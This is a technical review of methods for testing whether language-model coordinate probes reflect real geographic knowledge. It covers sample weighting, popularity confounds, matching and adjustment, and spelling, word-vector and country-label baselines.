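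The main coordinate-probing studies, including those by Gurnee and Tegmark, Godey and colleagues, and Barenholtz, do not report weighting their training places. Chu and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict coordinates from descriptions of places, minimising an unweighted average of squared errors.

Some of these studies average test errors by group, which amounts to reweighting the test set. For example, Godey and colleagues compute their Gini coefficient from country averages, so a country with five test places counts as much as one with 500.

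Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity errors show how much such a choice can matter. For Llama-2-7B with the standard training set, the average error was 0.071 over countries and 0.120 over types of place. They say part of the difference arises because the average over types leaves out populated places, which make up most of the data. Neither average is weighted by population or land area.

### What reweighting costs in precision

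A weighted average depends more on some places than on others, so it is usually less precise than an unweighted average of the same number of places. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Take a test set with 900 European and 100 Oceanian places. To give the two regions equal totals, a researcher can assign a weight of 1 to each European place and 9 to each Oceanian one. The effective sample size is then

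$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(900\times 1+100\times 9)^2}{900\times 1^2+100\times 9^2}=\frac{1{,}800^2}{9{,}000}=360$$

If errors vary equally in both regions, the weighted average of these 1,000 places is about as precise as an unweighted average of 360. Its margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as that of an unweighted average of all 1,000. Discarding 800 European places would also balance the regions, but the average would be less precise because only 200 places would remain.

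A compromise is to cap the weights. With a weight of 3 for each Oceanian place, the effective sample size rises to 800, which makes the average more precise, but Oceania then accounts for only a quarter of the total weight instead of half.

Weighting each place by its population can reduce the effective sample size far more. In the earlier invented sample of 1,000 places with between 1,000 and 10 million inhabitants, the largest city has almost a third of the total population, and the effective sample size is only about 9. If the probe misplaced that city, the weighted average error would be high even if every other prediction were accurate. Reporting errors separately by population group would be more informative here.

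Neighbouring places share errors, so the true precision may be even lower than the effective sample size implies. If the 100 Oceanian places are mostly in two Australian states, a weight of 9 does not make them representative of Oceania. Researchers who resample whole countries to estimate the margin of error should recalculate the weights for each resample.

### Sampling designs from prompting studies

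Researchers can avoid very unequal weights by starting with a better balanced set of places. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, which maps how language models rate locations on topics such as rainfall and population density. They combined two methods to choose 2,000 locations that were relevant to people but also covered the world well.

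The first was importance sampling by population density, which selects locations in densely populated areas more often. The second was farthest-point sampling, which spreads locations out. In its usual form, it starts with one location and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from all those already chosen. After London, it might choose a point in New Zealand, and it would add Paris only after filling much larger gaps elsewhere.

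Manvi and colleagues do not say how they combined the methods or how many locations came from each. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 2,000 locations to test six models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. This makes the two studies easier to compare, but carries over the unknown balance between population and coverage.

Neither study trained a coordinate probe, but a probing study could use the same design. It would need place names instead of map points, so the researcher could replace each point with the nearest named settlement in a gazetteer that has no popularity filter. The test set would then include places like Villa Tresmares.

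Farthest-point sampling favours remote islands and isolated villages, which are often obscure, so a probe could score worse on such a sample than on a random sample of settlements. Researchers can't calculate weights to correct for this because the method does not select places at random with known probabilities. It would be safer to report errors for the population-based and farthest-point samples separately.

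Liu and colleagues' sampling design is better suited to estimating an average. They divided a list of 11,377 urban centres by region and population and drew a random sample of 2,000. Each city's weight reflects its chance of selection, so a city with a one-in-ten chance represents ten cities on the full list. A probing study could use the same approach with smaller settlements and sample a larger share of the obscure ones. It would then have enough data to measure the model's errors on obscure places well, and the weights would keep those places from dominating the overall average.

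## Can popularity itself reveal location? Matching and adjustment

The popularity shortcut is possible even with a well-balanced set of places. It works only if activations reflect how well known a place is and popularity varies with latitude or longitude in the sample. There is fairly good evidence that activations carry information about population, but little evidence that popularity indicates location strongly enough to explain a high score.

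### Reading population from the same vectors

The main evidence comes from Liétard and colleagues, who trained probes to predict both population and coordinates from the same vectors. The vectors came from GPT-2, two sizes of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and Word2Vec, a set of fixed word vectors learned from news text. For the language models, they put each name into three short sentences, such as "She moved to [name]", and averaged the name's activations over the last four layers. They trained the probes on 80% of their 3,527 cities and tested them on the rest. For a smaller set of 249 countries and territories, they used five-fold cross-validation because there were so few examples.

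They averaged the error of the shuffled control over ten shuffles. The score is the proportion of that error that the real probe eliminates:

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error of the probe}}{\text{error of the shuffled control}}$$

The table gives this score for linear probes. The error is the average distance in kilometres for coordinates and the average squared error for population, so the columns for the two traits are not comparable.

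| Vectors | City coordinates | City population | Country population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 50% | 63% | −24% |
| BERT, base | 45% | 54% | 12% |
| BERT, large | 56% | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-2 | 36% | 45% | 37% |
| RoBERTa, base | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 47% | 53% | 12% |

The city results are consistent across models. Small neural networks did even better on population for every model except Word2Vec, with reductions of 62% to 71%. The linear results for countries are much weaker. GPT-2 has the highest score there only because its shuffled control did unusually badly, and its actual error was the largest of the six.

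Error reduction also shouldn't be read as R², because the control, a probe trained on shuffled values, can do worse than guessing the average. This makes the real probe look better. For BERT base, the neural network probe missed cities by 4,195 km on average and the linear probe by 3,780 km, yet the neural network probe has the higher error reduction (48% against 45%) because its control was worse.

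The result for population could also partly depend on location. If the Chinese cities in the list are larger on average than the American ones, a probe that reads only the country can predict some of the variation in population. Predicting population within each country would show whether the vectors contain information about population beyond what the country predicts, but Liétard and colleagues do not report this test.

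Heinzerling and Inui (2024) later found population information in a larger model, Llama-2-13B. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, they asked the model about six numeric properties, including population, latitude and longitude, using 1,000 well-known entities for each. They predicted each property from the activation at the last token of the entity's name, using partial least squares, a regression that searches for the few directions most closely related to the target. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, which reached 0.43. The regression failed on controls with shuffled values or random activations.

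Their target was the model's own answer, so R² measures agreement with that answer rather than with the true value. A probe could still use the model's population estimate as a shortcut, even if the estimate is wrong. More importantly, the question came before the name, as in "What is the population of Akhisar?". The activation could therefore reflect the request for a population, and the signal might be weaker in the activations of bare names that Gurnee and Tegmark used.

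Heinzerling and Inui also changed the activations along the directions they had found. A small change along the population direction moved the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 10 million. Such edits often also affected other properties. In Llama-2-13B, the rank correlation between the size of an edit and the answer averaged 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 in the 7B model. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for "small" and "large" and convert them into a population or a year depending on the question. If latitude shares such a direction with population, it will be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

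### The most that a popularity signal could explain

Suppose the activations contain a single popularity signal and no geography. If the signal's correlation with latitude is $r$, the best linear prediction accounts for $r^2$ of the variance in latitude. A correlation of 0.3 gives an R² of 0.09. The correlation would have to be about 0.94 to reach an R² of 0.88, the published world score for Llama-2-7B. Even the R² of 0.26 that fame alone gave in the earlier invented sample required a correlation of 0.51.

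The limit is tighter when the score is an average over both coordinates. A single signal gives each place one number, so a linear probe has to put all its predictions on one straight line across the map. If $\rho$ is the correlation between latitude and longitude in the sample, then

$$\frac{r_{\text{lat}}^2+r_{\text{lon}}^2}{2}\le\frac{1+|\rho|}{2}$$

If latitude and longitude are uncorrelated, a single signal can't average above 0.5 across the two. An average of 0.88 would require a correlation of at least 0.76 between latitude and longitude, so the places would have to lie close to a diagonal line on the map, which they don't in a dataset that covers every inhabited continent.

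A linear probe can sometimes exploit a curved relationship, because the activations may have separate directions for "famous" and "obscure". The corresponding limit for a popularity signal $s$ and a coordinate $y$ is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid s])}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

$\eta^2$ is the R² from predicting each place's coordinate as the average coordinate of all places with the same popularity. Suppose the obscure, moderately known and famous thirds of a sample have average latitudes of 45°, 15° and 45° north, with a standard deviation of 25° within each third. The linear correlation between popularity and latitude is zero, but $\eta^2$ is 200/825, or 0.24.

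Several popularity signals together can explain more of the variation in location than one alone, though usually less than the sum of their separate R² values. If page views and population each correlate at 0.3 with latitude and at 0.5 with each other, their combined R² is 0.12 instead of 0.18.

The shortcut is a more serious concern when the score is low. On New York City places, Llama-2-7B scored only 0.219, which a popularity signal could match if it had a correlation of 0.47 with each coordinate. Such a correlation is worth checking for because the city's best-known places are concentrated in Manhattan. Small models and early layers also score low enough that popularity could account for a large part of their scores.

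### Does popularity follow latitude or longitude?

The only published measurements directly relevant to this question are for countries. Godey and colleagues found no correlation between their counts of country names and longitude, and a weak positive one with latitude (p = 0.06). They do not give the size of the latitude correlation, but with 200 to 300 countries, a p-value of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.13. Country mentions would then account for less than 2% of the variance in latitude.

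This makes a large shortcut unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The relationship could be stronger between individual places, on a logarithmic scale, or in a dataset filtered by page views.

Heinzerling and Inui say that latitude and population are correlated because more people live in the northern hemisphere. That reason is not enough by itself, because the north could have more people by having more towns of the same average size as southern ones. A town's population would then give no information about its latitude. Researchers need to measure the correlation across the places in their own dataset.

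### A frequency-only baseline

The simplest check is to predict the coordinates from popularity without using the language model. A researcher would take the logarithms of each place's mention count, page views and population, fit a regression on the probe's training places, and score it on the probe's held-out places. The baseline should include both a linear version and one that divides each measure into about ten bins to catch curved relationships. Separate scores for latitude and longitude would show which coordinate popularity helps predict.

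Country-name counts are unsuitable for the flexible version. If France has 412,306 mentions and no other country has exactly that number, a flexible enough regression can use the count as a label for France and predict a point near the middle of the country. It could then reach a high R² even if popularity and location had no general relationship. Using mention counts for individual places, grouped into broad bins, avoids this problem.

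None of the main coordinate-probing studies appears to report a frequency-only baseline. Liétard and colleagues' shuffled control breaks every link between the vectors and the coordinates, so it can't tell a spatial signal from a popularity signal. Garg computes a comparable baseline, which he calls a floor, but from the spelling of names instead of their frequency. His normalisation would work for either:

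$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

If the frequency floor were 0.09 and the ceiling 1, the world score would fall only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87. The New York score would fall by about a third, from 0.219 to 0.14.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied models choosing which of two entities has the larger value of some property. At each checkpoint, it fitted separate regressions to predict the model's choices from the entities' frequencies, their order, or their true values. It found a phase in which models tended to choose whichever entity they had seen more often, whether or not the training data included examples of the task. A model can therefore use popularity in place of knowledge, although the study did not involve coordinates or probes for them.

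Such a baseline has revealed a strong confound in brain imaging. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Because men have larger brains on average, the researchers also predicted gender from brain size alone. This gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.78 or 0.81, depending on which tissue they used to estimate size, compared with 0.5 for chance. A high score from the full scans would therefore be weak evidence of finer differences in brain structure.

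### Matching towns with similar frequency

If the baseline scores well, researchers can use matching to compare places that differ in location but not in popularity. Suppose they want to know whether a probe locates European towns more accurately than South American towns that appear in text equally often. After excluding towns whose names can't be counted reliably, they would pair each town in one region with an unpaired town in the other whose mention count is within a factor of about 1.26 (a difference of at most 0.1 in base-10 logarithm). Aldermouth, with 5,000 mentions, could be paired with a South American port that has between about 4,000 and 6,300. Villa Tresmares, with five mentions, would need an equally obscure European village. They would discard towns without a match.

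In this invented example, each region has 1,000 towns.

| Mentions per town | European towns | Their mean error | South American towns | Their mean error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 100 | 900 km | 600 | 1,200 km | 100 |
| About 1,000 | 300 | 600 km | 300 | 800 km | 300 |
| About 10,000 | 600 | 300 km | 100 | 400 km | 100 |

Before matching, the mean error is 450 km in Europe and 1,000 km in South America, a gap of 550 km. In the 500 matched pairs, the means are 600 and 800 km, so the gap is 200 km.

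The researcher should then check that the matched groups are balanced. The standardised mean difference compares their average log frequencies, $\bar{f}_1$ and $\bar{f}_2$, with the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ within each group:

$$d=\frac{\bar{f}_1-\bar{f}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}}$$

In the example, $d$ falls from about 1.5 before matching to 0 afterwards. A common rule of thumb is to accept values below 0.1, but the averages can agree even when the distributions differ, so it helps to compare the distributions too. A significance test is a poor substitute because it can fail to detect a large imbalance when the sample is small.

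The matched gap describes only the towns that have a match. The gap would be 250 km if the pairs were weighted to represent all the South American towns, which are mostly obscure, and 150 km if they were weighted to represent the European towns. A matched comparison therefore needs a target population, as an average error does.

### What the matched gap leaves out

The matched gap should not replace the original one. A model may locate South American towns badly because its training text mentions them less often. In that case, frequency is part of how a town's region affects what the model encodes, and comparing towns of equal frequency removes that part of the effect. The 550 km gap measures how much worse the probe does on the South American towns in the list. The 200 km gap estimates what would remain if the two regions' towns appeared equally often.

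Even the remaining gap has several possible explanations. South American towns may appear in less informative passages, or their names may contain weaker clues to location. The regression may also pull predictions towards the average position more strongly in one region than in the other.

Matching on frequency can also make the towns less alike in other ways. In mostly English text, a European town with 5,000 mentions may be ordinary, while a South American place with as many could be a large city or a major tourist destination. Matching on population as well would make the paired places more alike in size but leave fewer pairs.

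Researchers can also test the shortcut by training a new probe on a matched sample. Frequency no longer helps this probe distinguish the two regions, so if the probe can still tell them apart, it must use something else. Its score might fall simply because it has fewer training places, so researchers should compare it with a probe trained on an unmatched sample that has the same number of towns from each region as the matched one. Frequency could still reveal location within a region, for example if a country's best-known towns are mostly on the coast.

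### How matching inflated scores in brain imaging

Discarding unmatched cases can raise a score for the wrong reason. Snoek and colleagues removed people from their sample until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender (p > 0.1). This left 117 of the 217 people for one type of scan and 131 for the other. Many of the scores rose, especially for scans of grey matter, even though having less data and losing a useful clue should have lowered them.

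Simulations suggested that matching can raise accuracy because it tends to remove cases that are hard to classify. In one simulated dataset of 1,000 cases, accuracy rose from 59% to 80% after matching. The classifier got 75% of the removed cases wrong, compared with 20% of the remaining ones. Snoek and colleagues chose this dataset because it had the largest increase among 1,000 simulations, so the increase is not typical. In a separate simulation with a wider range of settings, matching raised the score above the unadjusted one only when the data contained a real signal and the confound contributed relatively little to the prediction.

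The same problem could affect a coordinate probe. In the invented example, matching lowers the mean error for South American towns from 1,000 to 800 km only because it discards 500 obscure ones. Comparing errors within pairs avoids this mistake, but the result still applies only to the kinds of towns that remain.

*Confounds in neuroimaging* points out a related drawback of matching. Matching men and women on physical strength discards many people at the high and low ends, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range of people used to train the model. Matching European and South American towns on frequency would likewise remove many of Europe's most famous towns and South America's most obscure ones. A probe trained on the remaining towns might not work well on the kinds that were removed.

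### Regression adjustment

Regression adjustment keeps all the places and removes the part of each activation that frequency predicts. For number $j$ in the activation for place $i$, with log frequency $f_i$, a researcher fits

$$a_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta_jf_i+e_{ij}$$

on the training places and subtracts the prediction from every place, including the held-out ones:

$$a'_{ij}=a_{ij}-\hat{\alpha}_j-\hat{\beta}_jf_i$$

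The researcher then trains the coordinate probe on the adjusted activations. Adding frequency as an input to the probe would not work, because the probe's score would still include whatever frequency contributes.

Snoek and colleagues show why the adjustment must use only training data. When they fitted it to the whole brain-imaging sample first, scores fell below chance for one type of scan and for some analyses of the other. In simulated data with no real signal, accuracy should have been 50%, but it fell further below that as they added features or strengthened the correlation between the confound and the target, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation.

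Accuracy that low means the classifier learned a pattern that reversed in the test data. Adjusting the whole sample at once makes every feature exactly uncorrelated with the confound across all cases. If a feature still has a slight positive correlation among the training cases, it must have a negative one among the test cases. With many features, the classifier can combine these small reversals into predictions that are consistently wrong.

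When Snoek and colleagues refitted the adjustment within each training split, the simulated scores returned to chance, as they should. The brain-imaging scores were lower than without adjustment but still above chance. In the preprint, they concluded that this is the only method that appropriately controls for confounds. In the version published in *NeuroImage* in 2019, they wrote more cautiously that it is the only one of those tested that appears to do so.

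*Family lexicon* used this procedure in a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places. It estimated the effect of name length on the brain data in each training split, then removed that effect from both the training and test data.

For the full world set, adjusting before the split would probably do less damage than in these simulations, because there are about 32,000 training places and frequency seems only weakly related to location. The risk is greater in a matched sample of a few hundred towns, because each activation has thousands of numbers. Fitting the adjustment only to the training places takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to take the risk in either case.

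### Deleting a frequency direction

Another option is to remove a direction from the activations. The slopes $\beta_j$ from the regression form a vector $\beta$, which describes how the average activation changes with log frequency. A researcher can delete this direction by multiplying every activation by

$$P=I-\frac{\beta\beta^\top}{\beta^\top\beta}$$

After this step, no number in the activation is linearly correlated with frequency in the training data, so a linear probe can't predict frequency from the activation. Unlike regression adjustment, the method doesn't require mention counts for the held-out places.

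A researcher can also train a probe for frequency and delete the direction given by its weights. One deletion can leave frequency readable from other directions, because the activations may carry the same information in several places. The researcher would then have to train another frequency probe and repeat the deletion until frequency is no longer predictable.

All these versions can miss nonlinear traces of frequency. Suppose the activation vectors for familiar and obscure places point in the same directions, but those for familiar places are twice as long. If the directions average to zero across the world, frequency has no linear correlation with any single activation value, and neither linear adjustment nor deletion changes the activations. The length of the vector still reveals how familiar the place is. Snoek and colleagues note that a nonlinear decoder could exploit such a signal,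 and suggest using a nonlinear model for the adjustment as well.

### When the proxy is noisy

Adjustment removes only what the proxy measures. Suppose the activations encode only true familiarity, which has a correlation $r$ with latitude, and the researcher adjusts for a proxy such as log population. If the proxy shares a proportion $\lambda$ of its variance with familiarity, and its errors are unrelated to latitude, the R² after adjustment is

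$$R^2_{\text{after}}=(1-\lambda)\,r^2$$

If familiarity and latitude have a correlation of 0.6, the shortcut gives an R² of 0.36 before adjustment. If the proxy is as loosely related to familiarity as population is to name counts in Godey and colleagues' country data, $\lambda$ is about 0.27 and the R² after adjustment is still 0.26. A researcher might mistake this remaining R² for real spatial information because it persists after the control.

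A noisy proxy also undermines matching. Suppose European towns average ten times as many mentions as South American ones, and within each region half the variance in log page views reflects log mentions and the rest is noise. A European and a South American town with equal page views will still differ in mentions by a factor of about 3.2 on average, because the European town probably has fewer page views than its mentions would suggest and the South American town more. A balance check would miss this difference because it compares page views.

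Combining several proxies can reduce noise if their errors are independent, but it won't help much with an error they share, such as the bias toward English-language topics in both Wikipedia page views and links.

### When adjustment removes real geography

The opposite problem is that adjustment can lower the score of a probe that never used the shortcut. Suppose a model encodes exact latitude along one direction and log frequency along a perpendicular one. A probe can read latitude perfectly, so its R² is 1. If latitude and frequency have a correlation of $r$, both regression adjustment and deletion of $\beta$ remove the part of latitude that frequency predicts. On a standardised scale, the probe is left with latitude minus $r$ times frequency, and its score falls to

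$$R^2_{\text{after}}=1-r^2$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the score falls to 0.91, and with 0.6 it falls to 0.64. This drop of $r^2$ is exactly what a shortcut could have contributed, so we can't tell from its size whether the probe used one. A small drop still limits how much the shortcut could matter.

An artificial variable could help separate the explanations. A researcher would create it by adding random noise to each place's latitude until the result has the same correlation with latitude as log frequency does. Adjusting for this variable removes some real geography, but the variable is related to popularity only through latitude. In the example of a perfect map and a correlation of 0.6, both adjustments lower the score from 1 to 0.64. If the activations contained only popularity, adjusting for true frequency would lower the score from 0.36 to 0, while adjusting for the artificial variable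 would lower it to 0.17. A larger drop for frequency than for the artificial variable would therefore be evidence that the probe relies on popularity.

None of the main coordinate-probing studies appears to have matched places on frequency or removed frequency from the activations.

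## What spelling, word association and country membership predict

Popularity and page-view filters mostly make probes look better on familiar places, while place names can make them look better on unfamiliar ones. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid reading the activation at a token that names a state. But the last token can still draw on "Iowa" through attention, so the probe can use the state name anyway.

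If the data include all 99 Iowa counties, a random split puts about 79 in the training set. From those, the probe can learn to associate a trace of "Iowa" in the activation with a position near 42° north and 93° west. It can then place the other 20 counties to within about 300 km, even if the model has learned nothing about them.

In the United States, these labels correlate closely with obscurity. English Wikipedia puts the state in the titles of nearly all American towns and omits it for only about 30 well-known cities. Suppose half the places in a sample are obscure and half of the obscure ones have a label, so a quarter of the sample is labelled, as in the world set. Suppose also that, without labels, the mean error is 500 km for familiar places and 1,500 km for obscure ones. If a label cuts the error to 400 km, the mean for obscure places falls to 950 km, and the gap shrinks from 1,000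 to 450 km.

Deleting the labels would not solve the problem, because Alabama, Arkansas, Missouri and Texas each have a Dallas County. The error would then reflect ambiguity as well as missing knowledge. Reporting errors separately for places with and without a label would be better.

### What the letters of a name predict

Garg measured how well a regression can predict a place's position from spelling alone. He counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name, exactly as Llama-2 received it. "Iowa" contributes sequences including "Io", "owa" and "Iowa", and "Aldermouth" contributes "outh", which it shares with Plymouth and Bournemouth. He trained ridge regression, a small neural network and gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) on these counts. He then chose the best one using part of the training data and scored it on the published test places.

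To compare the result with the published probes, he used his normalised score with the ceiling set to 1. The score is then the share of the spelling baseline's unexplained variance that the probe explains, and it is negative if the probe does worse than the baseline.

| Places | Spelling baseline (95% interval) | Probe R², Llama-2-7B | Probe R², Llama-2-70B | Normalised, 7B | Normalised, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
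| World | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

On world places, a baseline that uses only the spelling of names reaches more than two-thirds of the 7B model's R². Its typical error is still much larger, at about 62% of the spread of the places, compared with 34% for the probe. The published scores for the world and the United States therefore reflect much more than spelling patterns in the training names.

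The normalised values are approximate because the ceiling and the baseline are uncertain. No method can locate "Springfield" reliably from its name, so the true ceiling is below 1. If it were 0.95 for the world places, the 7B model's normalised score would rise from 0.70 to about 0.80. A better way of reading the spelling would raise the baseline, and a baseline of 0.70 would lower the score to about 0.60.

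A high normalised score also doesn't show that the model has learned about individual places. The baseline learns what spellings indicate about location from about 32,000 training names, while the model was trained on trillions of tokens. The model may have learned that "Tresmares" is Spanish even if no similar name is in the probe's training set. The probe would then beat the baseline on Villa Tresmares using only the model's better information about the name.

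### Why obscurity alone can't explain New York's score

Gurnee and Tegmark attribute New York's low score to the obscurity of its places. Obscurity can explain why the activations add little information beyond the name, but the probe should still do about as well as the spelling baseline, which uses only the name's letters and contains no knowledge of any place. The 7B model's probe scores 0.22, below the baseline's entire 95% interval, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

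This may be because the probe reads only the last token. Garg points to borough names and numbers as likely clues, and these can come early in a name. In Manhattan and the Bronx, street numbers generally rise from south to north, so a school named after East 180th Street is probably north of one named after East 14th Street. By the last token, the activation may no longer contain the number in a form the probe can use. A more flexible probe, Gurnee and Tegmark's small neural network, did not help, scoring only 0.204 on the same activations.

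The improvement in the larger model is also ambiguous. The 70B model's 0.36 lies within the interval for spelling, so the larger model may simply preserve more of the clues in the name. Gurnee and Tegmark took the improvement as a sign that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities.

Llama-2 could still have a map of New York, because its activations could contain some knowledge of the city while losing some of the clues in the spelling. To check, a researcher could train one regression on the letter counts and the activations together. If it scored 0.45, for example, the activations would add 0.12 to the baseline of 0.33, even though they score only 0.22 alone. Garg reports such combined regressions for a simulated task and for a model trained on the board game Othello, but not for places.

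### What word associations predict

Barenholtz built a baseline from static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. He averaged the vectors for the words in each place name and trained a linear probe on the averages to predict latitude and longitude. On the world places, the mean R² for the two coordinates was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText.

To see which word associations such a probe could use, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words and correlated each place's coordinates with how close its GloVe vector was to each word's vector. The vectors of eastern places were closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", those of western places to American university names such as "Purdue" and "Baylor", and those of southern places to "dengue" and "Mozambican". The correlations reached 0.45.

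Two sets of static vectors, GloVe and fastText, cover at least one word in 85% and 92% of the names, respectively. The remaining names contain only words missing from the vocabulary, so many probably belong to obscure places. The static vectors' scores are hard to compare with the spelling baseline of 0.61, because that baseline covers all the names and could use nonlinear methods.

MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement from Barenholtz's laboratory, reports higher figures from an earlier version of the work, with an R² of 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates and historical birth years. The October 2026 version removes an analysis of 272 cities and relies on the much larger published dataset. If the 272 cities were mostly well known, their names would have had better-trained vectors, which could help explain the higher figures, but the two lists may also differ in how widely the cities are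 spread and how informative their names are.

### Vectors for individual places

Barenholtz's Wikipedia entity vectors avoid the ambiguity of names because each article has its own vector. Their R² of 0.79 matched Pythia-2.8B's (average difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.05) and was 0.11 lower than Llama-2-7B's (interval 0.07 to 0.24). Both intervals come from resampling whole countries.

The entity vectors match Pythia only on R², and Pythia's median error was about half as large. The comparison also favours the entity vectors because they are already linked to the right place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and because they are trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset. Barenholtz therefore treats them as an existence proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance, not as a fair competitor to the language model.

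The spelling baseline uses only Aldermouth's name, so subtracting it from a probe's score removes clues in the name. An entity vector for Aldermouth summarises the words and articles that appear around links to the port, so it contains the kind of knowledge that familiarity provides. Subtracting the entity-vector score would therefore also remove much of what the model has learned about the place.

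The 11% of places without an entity vector may be disproportionately obscure. Wikipedia2Vec, the software that produced the vectors, ignores articles with too few incoming links, according to its documentation, *Learning Embeddings*. But missing knowledge probably isn't the only reason language models do worse on these places, since averaged word vectors did worse on them too. Comparing the places' page views, population and incoming links with those of the other places would show directly whether they are more obscure, but Barenholtz does not report these figures for the missing places.

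### How much a country label explains

A probe could also score well if the activations encoded only which country a place is in, an objection Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. If the model has a separate feature for each country, the probe can weight each feature by that country's average latitude or longitude. It would then put every place near the middle of its country, using a map learned from its training coordinates and not from the model.

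Barenholtz calculated how well a probe could do if it knew only each place's country. He predicted each held-out place's position as the average position of the training places in its true country. This country oracle reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The best published score considered here, Llama-2-70B's 0.91, is lower than both.

The oracle never gets the country wrong, as a real model sometimes does. Suppose a model names the right country for 95% of places and a random place's country for the other 5%, and a probe predicts the country's average latitude. Measured as a share of the total variance, the squared error averages 0.04 for the correct cases and 1.96 for the wrong ones, so

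$$R^2=1-(0.95\times 0.04+0.05\times 1.96)\approx 0.86$$

This is close to Llama-2-7B's score of 0.88. A model that usually identifies the country could therefore get a similar score without any information about where places are within a country.

Measuring the order of places within each country is a better test of finer geography. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what remained.

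| Representation | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word average | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Within countries, the language models' correlations are higher than the word vectors' but still low. These correlations understate what the activations contain. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a country label could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

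The improvement makes sense because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. The standard probe can reduce its squared error far more by getting the country right than by ordering the places inside it, so its weights mostly distinguish countries. Without the country information, the new probe can fit local differences instead. Its overall R² was at most 0.01 because a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the within-country variance, which is only 4% of the total.

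Some of this local information may come from names, because state and province labels indicate where a place lies within its country. Barenholtz doesn't report the correlations separately for labelled places. He found that removing the part of the remaining activations related to static word vectors lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size barely changed them. Word associations therefore account for only part of the order within countries.

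Country membership can also produce errors that look like an effect of familiarity. Suppose the model represents only that Aldermouth is in Britain and Villa Tresmares is in Argentina. If the British training places average 53° north and the Argentine ones 34° south, a probe that predicts these averages is off by 2° of latitude, or about 220 km, for Aldermouth and by 9°, or about 1,000 km, for Villa Tresmares. The error is more than four times as large for Villa Tresmares, the obscure town, although the model has the same information about both.

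### Holding out countries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark answered the country objection by leaving each country out of the probe's training data in turn, then testing the probe on that country. If the activations contained only a separate feature for each country, the probe would have no useful weight for the missing country's feature, and its predictions there should be no better than chance.

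The predictions got worse but were still much better than chance. For Llama-2-7B, the average proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.170, where chance is 0.5. For a typical place in a test set of 7,900, about 1,340 other places' predictions would lie closer to its true location than its own prediction does, up from about 560. The larger models had similar errors, 0.156 for 13B and 0.164 for 70B. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but not at the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

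The paper acknowledges that the test doesn't rule out a hierarchy of non-spatial features. Suppose a probe is trained without any places in Argentina, but the activation for an Argentine town contains features for Spanish, the Andes and South American football. The probe has learned from Chile and Uruguay where places with those features are, so it can put the town in roughly the right area using only associations that neighbouring countries share.

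Barenholtz left out whole continents, which removes most of those neighbours. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 on random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average position. Static word vectors, entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B also had negative R² on both coordinates. Scoring explains part of the difference from the country test, because a prediction in roughly the right direction can have a good proximity error and still be thousands of kilometres away.

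A probe's failure on a continent left out of its training data doesn't prove that the model has no map either. Without the Americas, nearly all the training places lie in or close to the eastern hemisphere, so the probe has to extrapolate. Suppose the activations encode each longitude $\theta$ exactly, as a point on a circle with coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A linear probe trained on places spread evenly from 0° to 180° east would learn to predict $90^\circ-k\cos\theta$ for some positive $k$. For a place at 90° west, the cosine is zero, so the probe would predict 90° east and miss by 180°. Llama-2-7B's median longitude error in the Americas was 152.5°, which is compatible with either a curved map or no map at all.

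In New York, leaving whole boroughs out of the probe's training data had a stronger effect. The average proximity error rose from 0.331 to 0.473 for the 7B model and from 0.262 to 0.433 for the 70B model. That fits the spelling result, because a probe trained without places in the Bronx can't learn what "Bronx" in a name indicates. But a model that represented only which borough a place was in would produce a similar pattern.

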